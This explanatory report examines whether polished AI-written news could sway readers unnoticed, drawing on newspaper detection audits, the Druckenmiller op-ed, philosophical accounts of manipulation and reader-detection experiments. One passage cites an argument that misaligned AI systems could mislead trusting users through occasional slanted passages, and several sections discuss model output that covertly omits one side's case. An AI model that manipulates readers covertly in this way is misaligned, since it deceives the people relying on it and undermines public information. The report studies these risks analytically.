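# Could polished AI writing influence news readers without being detected?

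## AI-written news and the worry about it

Newspapers, news sites and the people who supply them with copy use large language models to draft, shorten, translate and polish text. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes such a model as a program that learns, often from hundreds of billions of words, to predict patterns in how people use language. Few of the resulting articles carry a notice that a model was used. Many readers think they can tell anyway, because chatbots write in a recognisable style. The worry is that models will come to write as well as good journalists, and with as much variety, so that readers lose a cue that now prompts them to ask who wanted an article written and why.

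In this report, text is AI-written if a model mostly chose the wording, regardless of who supplied the ideas. For example, a column is AI-written if the columnist dictates an argument to a chatbot and publishes the reply. Text is mixed if a person worded some passages and a model worded others. A stylistic sign is a habit of wording or structure that leads readers or software to suspect that a model wrote the text. A detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it.

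### How a language model writes

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From everything written so far it computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summing over all tokens j

The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. After the words "The mayor said on", the days of the week would share most of the probability, and the draw determines which one appears. T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer picks. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so unlikely words appear more often. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token (*Optimization Is Not All You Need*, 2026).

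Training on a large archive of text yields a base model, which continues a passage roughly as the archive would. Developers then train it further, to follow requests and give answers that people like. This later stage goes by the name of post-training. In one common method people rate the model's answers, the developers fit a second model that predicts the ratings (the reward), and they adjust the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The optimum of that compromise is the starting distribution with an exponential tilt:

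new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets how firmly the developers hold the model to its starting point.

To illustrate the tilt with invented numbers, suppose people end one paragraph in ten with a neat summarising sentence, and raters like such endings enough to multiply their weight by nine. The neat ending then has weight 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, the same as the plain ending, so the model writes it half the time. In an article of thirty paragraphs, a person would write about three of these sentences and the model about fifteen, each of them ordinary English but together unusually frequent.

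*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shows that if a model starts out writing exactly as people do, any such tilt toward preferred responses moves it away from them, even when people wrote every response in the training data. In experiments on all four combinations of model and dataset tested, models trained with weights based on human preferences assigned lower probability to what people had really written than models trained with equal weights did. Raters also share tastes, including a liking for the familiar, which research summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) treats as a root cause of models' output becoming narrower.

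Most of the AI-like style in chatbots' writing appears to come from post-training, the training developers add after a model has already learned to write. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Both continued the same openings of human-written texts (news, opinion, fiction, college essays or scientific abstracts), and the comparison kept only continuations about as long as the human original. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models', while its competitor GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Companies build detectors to catch chatbots, so part of the gap may reflect what the software learned to look for. But a measure that involves no detector also found a difference. The base models'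 text shared longer word-for-word stretches with an archive of pre-2023 writing than the post-trained models' text did.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) lists the signs of AI writing best known to readers: em dashes, items in threes, words such as "delve" and "testament", and contrasts of the form "it's not just X, it's Y". On sampled web pages, such contrasts rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 2.36 in January 2026, which is still only about one in every 4,200 words.

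AI writing styles vary by company. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and Meta's Llama models used none. The base version of one Llama model used a few, so Meta's post-training had removed them. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so a reader who treats em dashes as a sign of AI will sometimes mistake a person's writing for a model's.

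Models from different companies share other habits. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using minimal prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "keeper", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and half the stories had a lighthouse. For the Allen Institute's model, whose training data is public, only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training contained any of the eleven words, so a small share of training examples can evidently produce a widespread habit.

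In news prose, the signs of AI writing are subtler. For *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues gave models the headline and first three words of New York Times articles from early 2025 and had them write the opening paragraph. Models tuned to follow instructions, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than the newspaper's journalists and untuned models from 2023. The tuned models also avoided names, dates and measurements. Some of this vagueness arose because the prompts gave them few facts to report, and adding a reporter's notes would presumably reduce it. The models are also old by now.

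### How much news is AI-written

The largest count of newspaper articles is by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Between June and September 2025 they collected 186,507 articles from the online editions of 1,528 American newspapers and ran each one through Pangram, which sorts texts into human-written, mixed and AI-generated. It flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The shares differ a good deal within the sample. (These are the figures in the paper's latest version; earlier versions give others for some of the audits.)

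| Articles, June to September 2025 | Flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Papers with print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| Opinion pieces in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal | 4.5% |
| News in the same three papers | 0.7% |

The comparison by size is rough because circulation figures exist for only about half the articles and date mainly from 2019. AI use also varied by owner, with two newspaper groups above 15% and two others, including Hearst, below 1%. Weather had the highest average score for likely AI use of any topic, at 27.7%, but weather reports make up less than 1% of the sample and so account for very little of the AI-written news.

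Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on it. Mohit Iyyer, a co-author, says in the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* that readers generally cannot tell whether news or opinion comes from a person or from AI. The team has since added articles up to June 2026 to its website, AI News Audit (2025), and re-scored the collection with a newer version of Pangram, but it did not announce a new overall share to replace the 9% figure from the summer of 2025.

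Opinion pages differ from news pages because outsiders often write for them. In the three national papers, the flagged share of opinion pieces rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Politicians, executives and scientists accounted for much of it, while veteran columnists stayed below 0.5%. Writing for the news site Semafor a year after the newspaper audit, Albergotti (2026) reported on 310 guest columns from one month in the same papers (*AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*). Pangram rated 10 of them as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. That is about one in six, but it doesn't show a rise from the earlier 4.5%, because that figure also covers staff columnists.

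AI wording also reaches newspapers through their sources. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026), written for the company that makes Pangram, reports AI text in 48% of the releases that PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, carried in June 2026, roughly double the share a year earlier. Russell and colleagues describe an article that Pangram classed as human-written even though it contained an AI-generated quotation. The reporter had probably received the quotation already written that way.

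There is less evidence from outside the United States. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) used a different detector on three Turkish news outlets and flagged between 2.0% and 2.7% of sampled articles from January 2026. These shares are so small that detector error could explain much of them.

Estimates for the web as a whole are higher and vary more. Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in over a third of those published after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which corrects for detector error, puts the share at about one in four pages in August 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) covers a count by the firm Graphite, in which the share of new online articles written mainly by AI has stayed at around half since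 early 2025. These estimates differ partly because some samples include many old pages, which contain less AI text than new articles do. In 2025, AI text seems to have been much less common in newspapers than in new web articles in general.

All these figures come from AI detectors, and most come from one product, Pangram. Some of the newspaper audit's co-authors work for its maker, Pangram Labs. The most important error for such counts is the false positive, a human-written text that a detector wrongly calls AI-written. Russell and colleagues estimated the false positive rate from opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles would be false positives, but Pangram flagged some 17,000. False positives therefore cannot explain the total unless Pangram does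 far worse on local news than on national opinion writing. The baseline is higher for the web counts, for which Pew Research Center used a different version of the software, Open Pangram. That version flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Single articles are harder to judge than totals. GPTZero checked 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had called AI-generated and classed 108 of them as human. Pangram scored a Washington Post column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, as entirely AI-written. Schnell told Semafor that the thinking was original and that ChatGPT had helped to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Even when a detector is right about the wording, it can't show whose ideas the text contains.

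### The worry as an argument

The worry runs together several claims about style, goals and scale. Set out in order, they are:

1. Readers recognise machine writing by its style.
2. Better models can lose that style.
3. AI-written news can serve goals that readers would discount if they knew of them.
4. Without stylistic signs, readers will not discount those goals.
5. A few models write for many outlets, so small tilts add up.

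The conclusion is that public information becomes less trustworthy.

In this argument, readers discount a goal when they make allowance for it, as they do when a car maker describes its own car. If a company has a model write a press release and a short-staffed local paper prints it under a reporter's name, readers get the company's account without the warning that it came from the company. The goals might also belong to an owner, a government or the firm that built the model. The argument depends heavily on premise 4, which connects the claims about style to the claim about goals. A machine-like sentence is evidence about who chose the words but not direct evidence about who wanted them printed, so the argument works only if readers who notice the style also grow wary of the purpose.

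Premise 5 concerns slant, a systematic tilt in what a text selects, stresses or leaves out. Newspapers have always had slants, but they lean in different directions, so someone who reads several can compare them. If many newspapers draft with the same model, they all take on its slant, and comparing them no longer exposes it. The lighthouse stories show how similar the output of rival companies' models can be. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that where people hold diverse values, a model with uniform output will inevitably favour one part of the range.

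People worried about machine persuasion before ChatGPT. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes the computer engineer Wei Dai, who imagined systems that take any conclusion and target audience and return the most convincing arguments available. It also quotes a reply that most people may already live in a world where it is dangerous to take arguments at face value. In the version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the feared result is a society that becomes worse at noticing and solving problems of every kind, including those AI creates.

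*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is about systems whose goals conflict with those of the people who rely on them. It argues that people will mostly have good reason to trust what such a system tells them, so the question is whether they notice the occasional misleading passage, not whether they can resist a salesman. Other writers on AI risk expect that once models surpass people at rhetoric, the companies that own them will use them to sway public opinion, especially if public hostility becomes the main obstacle to building more AI.

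Russell and colleagues audited newspapers mainly because of more immediate concerns about transparency and factual accuracy. They manually checked 100 articles classed as AI-generated and 100 classed as human-written, and found at least one fabricated or wrong claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Their concern about opinion writing is closer to the five premises, because op-eds can shift beliefs and a model may make them more persuasive.

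The doubters disagree with different parts of the argument. Albergotti does not expect the style to disappear soon, arguing that AI companies earn their money from skills such as legal work and accounting and will not spend much on prose. On this view, better writing will have to wait for models that keep learning after their release. In *For now we do live in a world where it is possible*, Owen (2026) quotes Brunella Tipismana Urbano on disputes over AI and literature. Tipismana Urbano likens denying that most AI text is detectable to denying aeroplanes or vaccines. The claim begins with "for now" and covers only the present.

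Pachal (2026), in *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point*, agrees that readers judge on sight, and admits deleting em dashes for a year and a half in case someone took them for a chatbot's. But Pachal sees credibility as the real issue, and no detector can supply it. The op-ed in the title appeared in the Wall Street Journal in August 2026 under the name of Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, and attacked the Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market. Druckenmiller said afterwards that he writes everything with AI for the same reason he uses a calculator for mathematics. Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, defended the piece, saying that what counts is whether a contribution reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. Readers of the op-ed knew whose argument it was, and they could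 not have learned any more about his reasons for making it from a machine-like style.

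## What it means for influence to be undetectable

Readers of Druckenmiller's column knew whose argument it was, but for about a day they did not know that a chatbot had worded much of it. Someone reading the news can be unaware of three separate things: that a machine chose the words, that the text is slanted, and whose goals the slant serves. A text's principal is the person, organisation or system whose goals it serves.

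### Wording, slant and principal

Any one of these can stay hidden while readers know the other two. Suppose a company wants to dig a quarry outside a small town. If its director signs a column supporting the quarry and doesn't mention that a chatbot drafted it, only the machine wording is hidden. If the company publishes a daily digest of the dispute, labelled as AI-written and as its own, readers still can't see that the digest always leaves out the residents' best point, that the quarry could drain their wells. If the company secretly pays a resident to sign a column that openly supports the quarry and is labelled as AI-written, only the company's role is hidden.

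Some of these facts are more useful to a reader than others. Someone who knows that the digest comes from the quarry company can guess which side it favors and look for the residents' case elsewhere, even without spotting the omission. Knowing that a machine generated the wording doesn't help a reader do this, because either side could have used one.

Real and imagined cases combine the three in different ways.

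| Case | Wording | Slant | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weather report with a label | Known to be a machine's | Little room for any | Known |
| Druckenmiller's column | Machine's part hidden at first | Open | Known |
| Column ghostwritten by a public relations firm | A person's, but not the named author's | Open | Known, if the firm works for the named author |
| Accurate AI summary that always omits one side's best point | Known, if labelled | Hidden | Unclear, perhaps nobody |
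| AI-written article that an interested party secretly paid for | Known or hidden | Usually hidden | Hidden |

Influence is easiest to detect in weather reports. A resort might want sunny forecasts, but readers can compare them with the actual weather the next day. So weather is among the least worrying topics, even though it had the highest AI scores in the newspaper audit.

The summary could pass any fact-check because every sentence in it is true. It is slanted by what it omits, and readers can notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) similarly suggests that accurate statements in advertising and public information might still manipulate people through the choice of what to include.

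An AI label would do little to help readers of the article with the secret sponsor. They would learn that AI wrote it but not that someone paid for it, which they would need to know to allow for the sponsor's influence. The sponsor could have paid a human freelancer the same amount to write the same article.

### The Druckenmiller column and the ghostwriters

Druckenmiller's column, "Let the Bond Market Speak", appeared on a Monday. The economist Claudia Sahm ran it through Pangram and posted the result, which classified all of the text as AI. On Tuesday Druckenmiller confirmed to a reporter that he had used AI, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He denied that a model had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message." His account is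 compatible with Pangram's score, because a detector examines only the published text, not the suggestions he rejected.

The criticism that followed was mostly about effort. Pachal observes that nobody argued the column was wrong. People who noticed its machine-like phrases doubted how much thought had gone into it, and so doubted its credibility. This fits poorly with the fourth premise of the worry, that without stylistic signs readers will not discount the goals behind a text. Readers here did notice the signs, but they asked about laziness rather than goals. This is only one case, though, and readers had less reason to ask who was behind the column because it carried a famous investor's name.

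Newspapers have handled such columns in different ways. The Jewish World Review reported that the Journal did not tell readers about the AI when it published the piece or after Druckenmiller confirmed using it. Some of the paper's newsroom staff and their union raised concerns about the precedent, LoGiurato (2026) reported in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*. Earlier that month, the Financial Times had found that the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to condense a longer draft of a column. It added a note that disclosed this and said its code forbids AI in the writing process. Albergotti reported that the New York Times bans the use of AI to draft guest essays and that the Washington Post makes guest writers confirm they did not use it.

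Condensing a draft can matter more than polishing it, because whoever shortens it decides what to leave out. Hausmann could compare the short version with the long one, but an author who starts from a two-line prompt can check the result only against memory and judgement.

*Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes a column in which Gigot defended the Journal's decision by comparing AI with ghostwriters. Gigot points out that many politicians and chief executives employ speechwriters or hire a "Beltway writing shop", and asks how different that is from using AI to streamline an essay. He suspects that Druckenmiller had help from his human staff on earlier pieces. The Journal's own opinion writers are not allowed to let AI draft anything, because readers expect the writers' own prose as well as their ideas.

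People who dislike AI writing accept much of this comparison. In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, Kennedy (2026) explains that an op-ed ghostwriter talks with the person whose name will go on the piece, and that person approves the final text. Many op-eds are no more the named author's work than a major political speech is. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) adds that junior staff and outside PR firms have long written columns for well-known people without disclosure. Chua (2026) recalls in *Which Hunt?* that even before chatbots, Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg had systems that added machine-generated text to news stories under reporters' names. For Chua, whether it matters who wrote the words depends on what the reader came for. Someone reading a novel wants to know that the novelist assembled the words, but someone reading a president's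 op-ed wants the ideas and doesn't expect the president to have typed it.

Both sides draw conclusions about disclosure from the comparison with ghostwriting. Richard Tofel, whose newsletter Kennedy quotes, thinks disclosure is less pressing for both ghostwriters and AI because readers roughly understand how op-eds get written. He thinks editors should know who or what wrote a piece and make sure the person who signed it stands behind every word. Kennedy would prefer that newspapers disclose both. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Gigot doubts that disclosure would work in practice and asks whether editors would have to interrogate every contributor about how they used a chatbot.

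The comparison answers the complaint that an AI-written column misleads readers about who wrote the words, since columns have done that for decades. But it assumes that the helper contributes only wording, which critics dispute. Spiers, in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, argues that people work out complex ideas in language, so an author who delegates the sentences also delegates "the architecture of an argument". If so, readers get a model's reasoning when they wanted Druckenmiller's.

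An author also has less control over a chatbot than over a ghostwriter. A ghostwriter answers to the named author, who chose the writer, explained the brief, can ask why a paragraph is there and can hire someone else next time. The author can ask a chatbot about a paragraph too, but the reply is more generated text and may not give the real reason. The model may also favour certain conclusions because of its training, its maker's instructions or the documents it drew on, and the author and editor may not know. The column would then serve someone else's interests as well as the author's.

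Human ghostwriters can have divided loyalties too. A PR firm might write a chief executive's column while quietly serving another client's interests. But a firm writes for far fewer people than a popular model does, so its divided loyalties affect fewer columns.

The author's approval is some protection against this. It works well against claims the author disagrees with but poorly against things the author wouldn't notice, such as a missing objection. An investor with decades in the bond market would probably catch a slanted paragraph about bonds, but a chief executive signing a column on an unfamiliar subject might miss the slant. Tofel's rule that the signatory must stand behind every word is therefore a good safeguard against borrowed opinions, but a sincere author can follow it without knowing what the text leaves out. None of this shows that today's models have such aims. The reply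 identifies a risk that is much smaller with human ghostwriting, and only evidence about the models can show how large it is.

### Undetectable to whom

Whether influence is undetectable depends on who is looking and what they can examine. At least five observers matter, and experiments would have to test how well each one detects influence.

An ordinary reader has one article, its byline and what they already know about the subject. They may notice a loaded adjective or a phrase that chatbots overuse. A practised reader, such as an editor who handles AI text every day, knows many more of those phrases and so is more likely to recognise machine wording. That practice doesn't help with the other two facts. An editor who has never heard of the wells can't see that the article leaves them out, and the article's style doesn't reveal a payment.

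Even a perfect AI detector would show only whether AI wrote a text, not which side the text favors or whose interests it serves. If the quarry company and the residents used the same chatbot to write opposing columns, the detector would give both columns the same score.

An auditor with thousands of articles can find slants that no single article reveals. A reporter who leaves the wells out of one report may have lacked space. If 200 reports all omit the wells but mention the jobs the quarry would bring, lack of space is no longer a plausible explanation. The auditor can establish this without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the reports. But the pattern alone does not identify the principal, because it could result from a bribe, an editor's sincere support for the quarry, or a tendency the model acquired in training.

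An insider has access to the model and its instructions. If one of those instructions is to play down environmental objections, the insider can read it, delete it and see how the articles change. A slant that came from training may not be written down anywhere, so the insider would have to find it by testing. An insider at the AI company usually wouldn't know that the quarry's owner had paid the newspaper.

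Evidence of that payment would be in contracts and bank records, which a reporter or a court could uncover without reading the article. Evidence from outside the article also helped reveal Druckenmiller's use of AI. Sahm's detector result raised the suspicion, and a reporter confirmed it by asking him.

The five observers therefore cannot be ranked so that each sees everything the previous one sees and more. Readers of a single article might be unable to tell that a machine wrote it, while auditors still find slants and reporters still find sponsors. It is a much stronger claim that nobody can find out whose goals the news serves, and better prose alone would not make it true. Because published articles stay available, a better detector or a larger audit may later reveal influence that nobody noticed at the time, though possibly after the town has voted on the quarry.

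### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that manipulation is hidden influence on another person's decisions, which distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion. In the paper's example, a manager at a car dealership wants her sales staff to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that summer evenings bring in more buyers or by offering overtime pay, or she can coerce them by threatening to fire them. Either way, they understand what she is doing when they decide. Manipulation interferes with the decision itself, because the people making it are unaware of the influence or misunderstand how it works.

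Influence can be hidden even when everything said is true. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight. Friends who want this person to drink less share accurate articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing that their target will probably see them. The target reads the articles and decides not to drink, without knowing of the plan. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, although the articles are true and the target is better off. If the friends had instead paraded martinis in front of the target, that would have been temptation, not manipulation, because the target could have seen what they were doing and taken it into account.

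One objection is that nobody understands everything that affects their choices, which makes it hard to say what counts as hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that reasonable assumptions are enough, and smokers can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking. But if it emerged that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the public would rightly feel manipulated. The warnings would be identical and just as accurate, but the party behind them would not be the one smokers had assumed.

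On this account, whether an AI-written column manipulates anyone depends on what readers assume. If Tofel is right that readers know roughly how op-eds get written, ghostwriting hides little from them, and AI drafting will hide little once they expect it. But Spiers believes readers still assume contributors do their own writing. A secret sponsor violates readers' assumptions whether Tofel or Spiers is right.

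In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that people can manipulate others openly. In one of Klenk's examples, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she travels to New York. He wants her to feel guilty, and she may well know this, but she still cancels the trip. In another, a woman who works in online marketing starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

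Susser and colleagues reply to cases like the father's that if the daughter cannot resist the pressure, he has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has acted on bad reasons that she was able to examine. This keeps their definition consistent but departs from ordinary usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, and those are hard to miss. Some philosophers suggest that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim.

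Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether a salesman manipulates a customer would then depend on how alert the customer is, and governments might conclude that they should train the public instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they also define manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A salesman can engage in these even when the customer isn't fooled. But Klenk's warning about policy applies well to AI news, because teaching readers to spot em dashes puts the burden on them without restraining the people who pay for slanted articles.

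Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates you if they try to make you do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows you any reasons you may have to do so. Suppose the quarry company has a model generate hundreds of headlines, tests them on readers and keeps whichever raise support for the quarry, whether or not they give anyone a reason to support it. This is manipulation by Klenk's definition, even if the company puts its logo above every headline, but not by Susser and colleagues' definition, as long as readers understand what the company is doing.

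However the dispute is settled, a guilt trip that everyone can see is not undetected influence. The worry about AI news is about covert influence, which works only as long as readers don't know that someone intends it, or don't know who does. But if advertisements can move a woman who knows exactly who is behind them and why, as in the marketing example, then the remedy of naming the principal won't always enable readers to discount its goals. The example is a thought experiment, so it can show only that this is conceivable, not how often it happens.

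### Slant that nobody intended

Perhaps no one intended the summary to omit one side's best point every time. The people who rated the model's answers may have liked short, smooth summaries, and the residents' point about the wells takes two sentences of geology to explain. Training on those ratings would teach the model to drop that point, and opinion in the town could shift even though neither the AI company nor the newspaper had decided anything about quarries.

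Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because they hold that the influence must be hidden intentionally. They reason that people expect their choices to have causes they can't see but don't expect someone to be secretly interfering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out other options, using the example of an algorithm that tries variations of a website and keeps whatever gets people to buy or vote as desired. Philosophers could drop the requirement of intention, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. They could also hold the designers responsible if they did not take enough care to prevent the manipulation.

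Klenk's definition requires someone to have an aim, even though it seems made for careless systems. A company that tunes a news feed to keep people clicking meets the definition because it has an aim and disregards how it achieves it. The newspaper with the faulty summaries doesn't, because it has no aim for what readers think of the quarry.

The summary is best described as influencing readers on nobody's behalf so far. That can change even if the text stays the same. Suppose an auditor shows the editor that the summaries always drop the wells, and the editor leaves the tool as it is because the quarry company buys advertising. From then on the slant serves the newspaper's goals, and the newspaper is its principal. The editor might protest that every summary has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar excuse with the example of a man on a crowded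 subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he deliberately uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

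## Whether the signs of machine writing can be removed

The worry about AI news rests partly on the assumptions that readers recognise machine writing by its style and that better models can lose that style. In experiments, only some readers recognise machine writing this way. Models trained to imitate a particular author can already lose the style, at least in short passages of literary prose.

### Which readers can tell

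Most people do badly when asked to identify machine writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated short news texts online, making 2,318 judgments on a scale from 0 (certainly a machine) to 100 (certainly a person). The AI-written texts came from six models, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which are small enough to run on a good home computer. Each model's texts scored between 44 and 55 on average, about the same as the human-written texts.

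The comparison with human writing is weak because about 98% of the texts came from models. If the judgments split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human writing, too few to rule out a modest difference. But if participants had recognised the machine style, the models' scores would have been far below 50, and on average they were not. All six models are now old.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a group of readers who can tell AI-written articles from human-written ones. The three, who also worked on the newspaper audit, paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and the Associated Press. A model had written the other half from the title, subtitle, length and publication of a real article. Four of the freelancers rarely or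 never used chatbots for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI-written articles and 52% of the human-written ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, but rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five others often used chatbots for writing or editing, and on the same articles they flagged 93% of the AI-written ones and under 5% of the human-written ones. These five went on to read 300 articles in all, without training or being told which answers were right, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

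The frequent users recognized words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that a more advanced model varied "says" with "notes" and "explains", while journalists repeat "says". The other four suspected any unusual word and any neutral tone. They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although people make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots.

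Ordinary readers performed near chance in both studies, whether they were Loth and colleagues' participants or Russell and colleagues' four infrequent users. Experience explains much of the difference in results. Loth and colleagues found a hint of this too, as people who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately. The tasks also differed. The freelancers read whole articles, earned two dollars for each and had to explain every answer in a paragraph, while the website's visitors rated fragments and became less accurate after about thirty.

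Russell and colleagues showed that some people have the skill, but not how common it is. One of the first five freelancers they tried did almost perfectly, and they then recruited four more people with a similar background. Even these readers made mistakes. One caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, because this reader treated informality as a human trait. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in one batch as AI-written. The group's majority vote corrected such mistakes, but someone reading a newspaper alone doesn't have that check.

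*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated content was mostly close to chance. Of 24 results for text, only two were clearly better than chance. That count somewhat understates people's ability, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges instead of judgments. In one study, two people who assess applicants for a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the review counts this result as inconclusive because there were only two judges.

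One of the two clear successes depended on a warning. In a small study of text conversations, participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. In nearly all detection experiments, researchers effectively warn participants by asking them who wrote the text. Newspaper readers usually get no such warning, so they probably detect machine writing less often than the experiments suggest.

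### Hanania's readers

In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the American political commentator Richard Hanania describes a 2026 test of whether his followers could tell his writing from AI imitations. He wrote two short op-eds, one about the Senate candidate Graham Platner and one about housing and the "abundance" movement. He then gave Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT the topics and main arguments and told them to write in his style. His followers on X and Substack saw all three versions of each op-ed and guessed which was his. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

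| Op-ed | Responses | Chose Hanania's | Chose Claude's | Chose ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platner | 613 | 67% | 18% | 16% |
| Abundance | 592 | 47% | 38% | 16% |

Hanania concluded that Claude could already write his essays well enough to fool all but the most sophisticated readers. That fairly describes the results for the second op-ed, but two-thirds of respondents got the first one right. Regular readers did no better than people who barely knew his work. Confidence predicted accuracy better than familiarity did. On the Platner piece, 81% of those who were most confident beforehand chose correctly, against 48% of those with no confidence. Russell and colleagues, by contrast, found that freelancers were overconfident. The results differ perhaps because many of Hanania's followers use chatbots and have some idea of how well they can spot AI writing.

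Younger respondents also did better. On the Platner piece, 75% of those under 25 answered correctly, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over, although only 41 respondents were 55 or older. The age gap was smaller and less regular on the second op-ed. The respondents were volunteers and about 90% were men, so the percentages can't be generalized to newspaper readers.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer of fiction and commentary on AI, replied on the forum LessWrong that the right answers were obvious. Hanania writes plainly, and both models had written in the slick, clever voice that chatbots now use by default. Claude had introduced Platner with a string of three noun phrases, and both models kept hinting at a foolish majority who had missed the point. On this account, the respondents who chose correctly had noticed such habits, while the others relied on outdated ideas of what chatbots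 can do or are allowed to say.

The respondents' comments give this some support. One picked Claude's version of the Platner essay because a joke Claude had made up, comparing a politician to a "substitute math teacher having a stroke," seemed too funny and too rude for a machine. On the second op-ed, 32 people mentioned El Salvador or its president, Nayib Bukele, a subject Claude had introduced, and 22 of them chose the wrong text. Claude had evidently learned what Hanania likes to write about, and readers took the familiar subject as proof that he was the author. Still, the reply is based on an impression of the texts rather than a blind test, and the answers can look more obvious to someone who already knows them.

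nostalgebraist doesn't find the survival of these signs reassuring. The reply takes them as evidence that AI companies currently care more about coding than about prose, and argues that today's models could already imitate Hanania much better if their makers wanted them to. The base models in Anand and colleagues' study point the same way, because their prose mostly lacked the usual signs. Albergotti also explains the style by companies' priorities but expects it to last. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what companies will pay for, and that could change quickly if a large customer asked for better prose.

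nostalgebraist expects readers to learn the signs as they see more AI text, and suggests that younger respondents did better because they already see more of it. That would help only while the signs stay roughly the same. Learning to distrust "delve", for example, is of little use once companies have trained their models to avoid the word.

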